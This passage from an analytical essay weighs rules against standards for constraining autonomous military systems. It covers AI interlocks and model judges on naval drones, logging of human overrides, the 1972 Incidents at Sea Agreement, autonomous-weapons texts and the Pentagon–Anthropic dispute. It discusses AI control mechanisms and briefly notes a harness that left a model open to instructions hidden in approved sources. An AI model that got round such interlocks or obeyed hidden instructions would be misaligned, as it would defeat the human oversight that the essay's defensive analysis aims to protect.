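The defence section treats a mission plan as one of these legal documents. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and adds deterministic clauses to it, and the system records which officer approves the plan. The worked example is an uncrewed search-and-rescue aircraft that flies in the mountains and is expected to lose its radio link. A chip inside the aircraft holds four clauses and blocks any manoeuvre that breaks them, with or without the link. Two more clauses run on the central system when contact returns. For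 weapons, the plan could fix the area, the period and the classes of target, and the system's authority would lapse at those limits even if nobody could reach it. Some kinds of attack could also require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer, each through their own system.

Authority that expires automatically protects against a boat continuing to fight because news of a ceasefire never reached it. But if the patrol's authority lasts six hours, an opponent who jams the radio for six hours will then face boats that cannot fire. AULA also responds to a flood of requests by narrowing the agent's scope or requiring a second approver. This protects tired reviewers in a company, but an opponent could provoke the flood to trigger those restrictions. A navy would need a narrow exception for defending crewed ships.

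Blycha and colleagues acknowledge many limits. The results depend on the drafting, and the clauses do not constrain anything the drafter leaves out. The architecture cannot make an officer think before approving a request. Commanders and legal officers still have to judge whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and whether the expected harm is proportionate, and new weapons still need a legal review. The claims that AULA prevents particular failures still need a formal specification and a full account of the attacks it must withstand. Blycha and colleagues have not measured the delay that the interlock adds to each act, and they leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for later work.

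AULA also lacks empirical validation. Simulations at a supercomputing centre are comparing the harm that agents cause with and without it, but have not yet produced quantitative results. The closest evidence in the paper comes from "governance harnesses", which surround a language model with fixed checks and were built for Australian public-sector advice. In one study of about 12,600 responses, a harness improved all four models tested. In another, a harness narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates of ten models from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. These results support putting fixed rules outside the model. But the systems answered single questions from the public service, and the first study's recommendations explicitly exclude agents that act over many steps. A related test showed that a harness could make a model more vulnerable to instructions hidden in approved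 sources, until its designers added another check.

### When holding fire costs lives

If the limit wrongly blocks a shot in combat, the chance to correct the mistake may pass before an officer answers. A boat that waits for that answer before shooting down a missile can lose the ship it is escorting. If forty sailors die, their government may bomb a base ashore, a far larger escalation than the shot the limit blocked.

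One of the best-known complaints about waiting concerns the failure to kill Mullah Omar. Gersten told Defense Daily that American forces chased Omar for years while he ran the Taliban's insurgency. The lawyer had applied the same default as the line rule, which is to hold fire when a fact is unknown. But this account comes from an officer who wanted to shoot, and it does not establish who the four people were. Nobody knows how the war would have gone without Omar.

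David Deptula, a retired general who directed the air operations centre that day, argues more broadly that a cut-off of zero gives the enemy "the gift of time", which Islamic State used to commit atrocities. This is a serious objection to counting only the deaths that an attack causes. But it doesn't show that the cut-off should be high, because the lives that a faster campaign would save are much harder to estimate than the deaths of civilians near a strike.

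Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that the Pentagon had responded partly by letting the campaign's commander approve riskier strikes that Central Command used to decide, because brief opportunities disappeared while officers asked for permission. Officials also described a sliding scale, under which a strike could put more civilians at risk if it would stop fighters from causing greater harm.

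The next table uses the patrol's figures to show how much the penalty for delay matters. It again assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a missed escalation and 10 to an officer's decision. The last column adds 100 for each harmless shot that the limit delays.

| Limit | Missed escalations | False blocks | Sent to officers | Cost without delay | Cost with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line rule | 30 | 100 | 170 | 31,700 | 41,700 |
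| Model judge | 10 | 45 | 135 | 11,350 | 15,850 |
| Judge may only add restraint | 3 | 140 | 237 | 5,370 | 19,370 |
| Judge may waive the rule | 37 | 5 | 68 | 37,680 | 38,180 |

The judge that may only add restraint produces the smallest loss if delay does no harm. Once delaying a harmless shot causes a loss of more than about 63 units, the model judge alone does better. The waivable rule is the best of the four only when a delay causes a loss of more than about 658 units, or two-thirds of the loss from a missed escalation. So large a loss from delay would be reasonable to assume for an incoming missile but extraordinary for a drifting mine.

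These costs assume that the judge works as measured. At a delay cost of 100, the restraint-only design costs 3,520 units a year more than the model alone because it adds 95 false blocks, but it caps the damage if the judge stops blocking. A navy could treat this extra cost as an insurance premium. If the judge allowed everything, the patrol would miss 30 escalations under the rule and 100 without it, a difference of 70,000 units before counting delays and officers' time.

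A single limit for every mission therefore makes little sense. The boats could use the restraint-only design on ordinary patrols and have a narrow permission to intercept missiles when they escort a crewed ship. An officer should switch between the two, and the log should record when. If the judge could switch between them, it could in effect waive the rule.

### Recording a human override

A reviewer needs a good record of the shots that humans order to distinguish an officer who weighed the case from one who pressed "approve" out of habit. The log already has to identify the officer, the target and the time. Under a hybrid limit, the log must also record which part of the limit blocked the shot, because overriding the line rule to destroy a mine is routine, but overriding a judge that has identified a crewed vessel needs an explanation.

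The approval should cover one specific shot. In AULA, the human receives a fixed description of the proposed act, and the interlock carries out only that act. On a boat, the description would include the target, the weapon, the aiming point and the approval's expiry time. If the target vessel turns round or people appear on its deck before the boat fires, the boat should request approval again.

The record must also be stored with the decision it changed. Blycha and colleagues criticise an arrangement that lets staff approve an AI agent's requests in the messaging service Slack. The message is stored apart from the permission it altered, and people can later edit or delete it. A spoken order over the radio creates a similar problem unless the boat stores the recording with the blocked proposal. The officer can add reasons afterwards, when there is time, but the log should mark them as later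 additions.

Refusals should be recorded as well, because reviewers cannot tell from approvals alone whether officers are approving proposals without assessing them. Under the restraint-only design, officers receive 237 proposals a year, 97 of them escalatory. If they approve 95 per cent, they refuse only about 12, so they order at least 85 escalatory shots even though the software keeps the limit perfectly. Reviewers should also compare how long officers took to answer. An officer may have only two seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but two seconds is too short to assess a fishing boat.

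Dai and colleagues would tie each such warning sign to an action decided in advance and a person responsible for taking it. The navy might require a second officer whenever approvals exceed 80 per cent in a month, and name the person who must find out why. A high rate could mean that the officers are careless or that the limit blocks too many harmless shots.

Approvals are dangerous as training data until someone has made that distinction. AULA's learning component would detect when a human consistently approves a class of acts and propose changing the clauses so that the system no longer needed approval for them. Trained on Gersten's calls to General Austin, it would presumably have proposed a permanent cut-off of 15. The officers' panel should first judge a sample of the approved shots without seeing the approving officer's decisions.

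## Agreeing limits with other states and with suppliers

Unlike the navy's reviewers, officials in the neighbouring state cannot read the boats' logs. They have to use their own radar data on where and when shells land to work out whether the patrol is keeping its limit.

A limit that two navies share must be triggered by facts that both can observe. Suppose officers approve the 100 harmless shots a year that the line rule holds back, such as those at mines, and refuse the 70 escalatory ones. The neighbour's radar records 100 shots landing on its side of the line. All of them comply with the rule, but the neighbour cannot tell them from 100 software failures because it never saw the orders. The two navies could ban all fire across the line, ordered or not, and leave each side to clear its own mines. Or they could keep the exception and require the firing side to announce each ordered shot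 beforehand on an open radio channel, so that both would recognise an unannounced shot as a breach. The announcement would make the government answerable for the shot, though it wouldn't prove that a human made the decision.

### Conspicuous limits

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling considered how enemies who barely communicate can still limit a war. Germany and its Western enemies held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Schelling pointed out that they could have observed many other limits, some perhaps more sensible, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. But each of these raises further questions about how much gas to allow and where, and two enemies guessing at each other's intentions would probably not have settled on the same answers.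 "No gas" was the one limit that each side could expect the other to think of. For the same reason, Schelling thought that wars tend to stop at rivers, shorelines and parallels of latitude, and at differences of kind, such as that between nuclear and conventional weapons.

On this argument, a limit holds because both sides can see at once when someone breaks it, even if it fits its purpose badly. The patrol's standard doesn't allow this, because the neighbour does not know what the model judge counts as a serious escalation, and that may change with the next version of the model. Both sides can see at once when someone breaks a ban on firing across listed coordinates, although the ban misses 30 escalations a year.

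The usual objection to a limit everyone knows is that it invites action just short of it, whereas an opponent who cannot tell where the reaction begins may keep further away. Schelling was aware of this problem, but one of the book's best-known examples suggests that vagueness is a poor solution. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. Because "in" was never precisely defined, no single step seems worth punishing.

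Whether a clear line helps depends on the opponent. It helps two navies that mainly fear an accident, but a navy that wants to harass the other can use it as a guide to what it will get away with. Autonomous boats make such harassment worse, because software can hold a boat ten metres from a line all day, which few human captains would attempt. Setting the agreed line well short of real harm would help here too, but each side would lose some freedom of movement.

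If a boundary is disputed, a government that signs a list of coordinates may seem to accept them as the border. Negotiators can add a clause stating that the line does not affect either side's claim, but a government may still worry about the precedent, as the United States did when it negotiated with the Soviet Union in 1971.

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In May 1967 two Soviet destroyers collided with the USS *Walker* on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, proposed that the government consider letting the Navy fire when Soviet ships challenged it in this way. The Johnson administration instead offered talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet government accepted two and a half years later. The historian David Winkler recounts this in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

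By October 1971 the delegations agreed on most points, but the Soviets insisted on fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft. Winkler gives two reasons for the American refusal. Naval intelligence wanted to get close to Soviet ships, which were much harder to see in port than American ones, since American ships often opened to visitors abroad. Officials also feared that fixed distances would set a dangerous precedent for separate negotiations on the law of the sea.

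The Soviet reasons are less certain. At a reception in Leningrad, a senior Soviet captain told Robert Congdon, an American delegate, that the fleet had grown so fast that it had given new missile cruisers to commanders in their early thirties. Some lacked the maturity or the shiphandling skill, the captain said, and the navy wanted some controls. His account fits a familiar argument for rules, that the people who would apply a standard cannot yet apply it well. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, suspected another motive, that formal rules, perhaps including distances, would make the US Navy treat a weaker fleet as its equal. Both explanations may be true, and American participants later told Winkler that the proposal was probably benign.

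White House papers from the following month show that aircraft were the main unresolved issue. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Sonnenfeldt (1971) reports that John Warner, the head of the American delegation, expected the Soviets to withhold final approval until the United States made some concessions on encounters between aircraft. In *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) then ordered a study of probable Soviet positions on American military aircraft flying near Soviet aircraft and ships. Neither document mentions fixed distances, so the evidence that the Soviets wanted them comes from later histories. Richard Moss of the US Naval War College, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, agrees with Winkler that the Soviets wanted fixed distances, and adds that they conceded in return for a promise that the two sides could revisit the subject. Warner and Admiral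 Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

The agreement's duties on spacing are standards. Ships must remain "well clear" to avoid the risk of collision (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). Surveillance ships must also keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they watch, and aircraft commanders must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Other clauses are rules that forbid simulated attacks, shining lights on the other side's bridge, launching objects towards its ships and performing aerobatics over them.

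The two navies wrote rules against acts that neither needed to commit, but kept a standard for how close ships could come, because at least one of them had a reason to approach. Negotiators can probably expect the same pattern elsewhere. A ban on aiming weapons at a crewed vessel during a routine encounter should be easier to agree on than a minimum distance.

Each side reports incidents through its naval attachés, and delegations meet every year to review them. At these meetings, officers from both navies can tell each other which manoeuvres they consider too close. No court interprets "well clear", but past cases still give the standard some of its meaning, much as they would in court. Winkler found that the Soviets kept sending the same delegates and sometimes admitted fault. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American salvage operation,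 but stopped when the Americans told them to. An American admiral who took part in the next annual review said the Soviets did everything they could to preserve the agreement.

In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said that incidents between American and Soviet ships were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. This was an official's impression, and Soviet captains' growing experience would have reduced the number even without the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But the agreement stayed in force through the worst years of the late Cold War, and by 1996 eleven other countries had signed similar ones with Russia. A standard can evidently work between rivals when both want to avoid a collision and their officers keep meeting.

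### Would distances work better for machines?

Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2016, and Moss argues that the United States should reconsider. American commanders must defend their ships against hostile intent, and intent is hard to judge when an attack aircraft flies past at deck level. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 came within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots. Radar and satellite navigation now make distance easy to measure, and cameras record breaches. Ships can also watch each other from further away than in 1972, which weakens the old American objection about intelligence, though it may not remove it.

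This argument is stronger for uncrewed boats. Soviet and American captains could disagree about what "well clear" meant, but they had all learned to handle ships, and a captain who misjudged a distance could notice the other crew's alarm. Two model judges trained by rival contractors may share much less. Suppose one treats 200 metres as well clear and the other treats anything under 600 metres as harassment. The first boat may approach to 300 metres with no hostile purpose and provoke a response from the second. Neither navy will let the other inspect its model, so they may discover the difference only when it causes an incident.

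A fixed distance of 500 metres would remove that misunderstanding if the agreement also allowed for measurement error. Suppose, for illustration, that each boat's radar has an error with a standard deviation of 15 metres. If one boat keeps exactly 500 metres away by its own radar, the other boat's readings will vary around 500 metres with a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²), or about 21 metres. Half of those readings would show an unintended breach. If the parties protest only about readings below 440 metres, a boat that keeps to 500 metres by its own radar will cause a protest in about one encounter in 430.

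A minimum distance of 500 metres still doesn't restrict what a boat does at 501 metres, where it could follow a fishing vessel for three days or block its way home. The agreement would also need a general duty covering such conduct, and annual meetings at which officers could bring the logs and argue about them.

### Who judges an attack afterwards

The law of war has the same problem with outsiders, on a larger scale. Some of its older provisions are very precise. The Third Geneva Convention, for example, fixes the monthly advance of pay for a prisoner of war at eight Swiss francs for ranks below sergeant and 75 for a general. Cohen (2008), in *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law*, argues that the law has since moved from rules to standards, so more decisions come after the fact. Courts drove much of this change, since judges tend to want room to do justice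 in each case. Cohen also suggests that the change need not make the law stricter. A court that could apply only the rules of war might completely forbid a measure that it now allows subject to a general standard of human rights.

Townley's article describes a more mixed history. In 1956 the Red Cross proposed that armies attack only types of object that countries generally accepted as military, and attached a list. It thought the attacking side should not be the only judge of what was military, because in the tense atmosphere of war that side could justify any destruction. The states that negotiated Protocol I in the 1970s dropped the list and adopted a test that depends on the circumstances of each case. They also replaced a proposed ban on attacking dams and similar works with one that depends on the attack's expected results, as the United States had wanted.

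On the bombing of whole areas, however, the negotiators rejected a looser standard. Several countries proposed requiring an army to attack separate targets individually only where this was "reasonably possible". Others objected that only the attacker could decide what was possible, and the final text forbids treating clearly separate military targets in a populated area as one. The negotiators also replaced a general ban on killing "treacherously" with one that includes a list of examples.

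The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia then pushed the law further towards standards, often asking what a reasonable commander or person would have concluded. To decide whether an attacker should have recognised a victim as a civilian, it considered the distance to the fighting, the victim's clothing, age and activity, and how well the attacker could see. Townley's explanation is that courts apply the law after the event, which suits standards, and that the tribunal also had to judge internal wars, for which few detailed treaty rules existed.

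People without access to military files began to judge attacks within days. Human rights groups and UN investigators reported on Syria, Yemen and Gaza in detail, but usually did not know what the attacker had aimed at or why. They therefore relied on what they could see, such as the weapon used and the number of civilians killed. In a UN Security Council debate in January 2016, 17 of the 71 states that spoke mentioned "indiscriminate" attacks. In law, the word mainly covers unaimed attacks and weapons that cannot be aimed or controlled, but in public debate it often means any attack that kills many civilians. The legal scholar William Fenrick had predicted that soldiers who know the facts would use one version of the law and reviewers who do not would use another.

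The 200-metre test in the *Gotovina* case judged attacks by their visible effects, and its failure on appeal is a reason for caution. But Townley warns that demand for such tests will continue. If governments offer no test that outsiders can apply, critics will press for bans on whole classes of weapon, including some with lawful uses. One of Townley's examples is the campaign against autonomous weapons. Some of its supporters call these weapons inherently indiscriminate, although they might be used safely under the sea or against isolated tanks. Townley would rather assess certain categories of attack beforehand, by their risk of being unlawful.

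Suppose one of the patrol's boats sinks a vessel and the navy announces that its model judge gave the shot a score of 0.02. Outsiders can't check this, and publishing the full log would reveal what the boat's sensors can do. The navy can partly solve this problem by sending a neutral institution a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which doesn't disclose the log's contents. If the navy later has to release one entry, outsiders can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the entry since that day. They would still have to take the navy's word that the original entry was accurate, because the fingerprint can't reveal a faulty sensor.

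### Current texts on autonomous weapons

Bodansky observes that states find it easier to agree on standards than on rules, because governments can sign the same words and interpret them differently. Most official language on autonomous weapons consists of standards, while the Red Cross has proposed something closer to rules.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no single level of supervision suits every weapon. The directive also sets a procedural rule that named senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised guns that defend ships against missiles.

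A group of government experts at the UN has worked on a draft under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 2025 working text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the American phrase. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the material for states to consider in November 2026 as a possible basis for a future instrument.

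In 2021 the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and any designed or used to attack people. It proposed restricting the others by type of target, duration, area and scale, and generally keeping them away from civilians.

| Clause | Form | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| US directive: "appropriate" human judgment | Standard | Almost nothing |
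| US directive: approval by named officials | Rule | Only what the Pentagon publishes |
| UN working text: "context-appropriate" judgement and control | Standard | Almost nothing |
| Red Cross: no weapons with unpredictable effects | Standard | Very little without test results |
| Red Cross: no autonomous weapons against people | Rule | Whether people died, but not whether a machine selected them |
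| Red Cross: only targets that are military by nature | Mostly a rule | Often the type of target, from images or wreckage |
| Red Cross: limits on duration, area and scale | Rule, once someone supplies the numbers | Where, when and how often the weapon fired |

The clause on targets relies on an object's nature, the most rule-like part of an otherwise flexible test. Under Protocol I, an object can become a military target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is military by nature whatever it is doing, while a school's use can change from one day to the next as soldiers occupy it or leave. For the patrol, the clause would allow autonomous fire at mines and uncrewed attack boats but not at a fishing boat suspected of carrying weapons.

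The limits on duration, area and scale, like the "SPECIFY" entries in the Sanremo handbook, leave someone else to supply the numbers. A navy that authorised its boats for a year across an entire ocean could claim to have set a duration and an area, so the clause needs either a maximum or a duty to publish the figures. If the navy announced that its boats might fire only in one ten-square-mile box between six in the morning and noon, the neighbour could recognise any shot outside that area or those hours as a breach. The 1972 agreement already requires several days' notice of activities that endanger ships or aircraft. But the announcement would also show an opponent where and when the boats can't fire on their own.

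The case for flexible wording is reasonable. A gun that intercepts missiles and a drone that searches for vehicles need different supervision, and a rule that suited both would be very long or very loose. A treaty drafted now might also forbid a future weapon that would harm fewer civilians than current ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the United States largely wants individual states to impose controls in line with existing law.

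The case for rules is that the American term "appropriate" lets each government judge its own weapons, usually in secret, which gives an opponent no reason to trust the result. If autonomous attacks on people were banned, soldiers, manufacturers and critics would at least know what to expect. But even the Red Cross uses both rules and standards. During the November conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve "meaningful human control". Without the paper's specific proposals, that phrase is as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

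### The decision in Geneva

States met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of 50, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a strict mandate under which experts would negotiate for 25 days during 2027 and then deliver a draft protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Løvold warns that opponents could use further delaying tactics at a later meeting to stop the instrument from becoming a binding protocol.

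The verb "elaborating" shows how vague wording helps states agree. Supporters of a treaty can describe "elaborating an instrument" as the start of work on one, and opponents can say they promised no such thing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called the decision an "empty agreement". He may be right, since any single state can block consensus. But the decision gives the experts a text to write, which a refusal would not have done.

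The argument in Geneva was mostly about whether limits should bind states in law, which is a separate question from whether they should be rules or standards. The 1972 agreement binds its parties but relies on phrases such as "well clear". The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is not binding, though Moss notes that the United States and China both use it. A treaty that required "context-appropriate" control might affect the patrol less than an informal understanding between two admirals to keep their boats 500 metres apart.

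Small agreements of that kind are also quicker to make. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports warnings from humanitarian groups that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. Two neighbouring navies don't need every other state's consent to exchange coordinates, agree on a radio signal and meet once a year. This wouldn't protect people in other wars, so it can't replace a treaty, but it could give a treaty's drafters some tested wording.

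### A supplier's two prohibitions

Companies that supply AI to armed forces may also want limits that they can recognise and check. In 2026 this led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

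Anthropic wanted two fixed prohibitions. The Pentagon's phrase works more like a standard, because someone has to judge whether each new use is lawful, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would normally judge first. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do with scattered personal data. The Pentagon answered that elected governments and the law should decide how the military operates, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful missions. Both arguments are as much about who decides as about what the limit should be.

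The prohibitions leave room for interpretation, because someone would have to decide whether a boat that shoots at mines under the line rule is an autonomous weapon, and at what point surveillance becomes "mass". "Any lawful purpose" can come to permit more if the law or the government's reading of it changes, without anyone reopening the contract.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court as retaliation for its speech. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

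A supplier can enforce a prohibition only if it can see how the customer uses the model or can change what the model does, and armed forces have good reasons to allow neither. For example, a navy would not send a boat to sea if a contractor, or a spy working there, could switch off its gun.

The patrol's navy and its supplier could avoid this by putting the prohibition in the separate enforcement program. Both would inspect the program before delivery, and neither could change it without the other's cryptographic key. An auditor with a security clearance could then read the logs and tell the supplier only whether a breach had occurred. This arrangement suits a rule such as *no shot at a vessel with people aboard without a human order*, if the logs include the camera images, but not the standard "any lawful purpose", because the auditor would have to reassess the legal judgment of the navy's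 lawyers on every contested shot.
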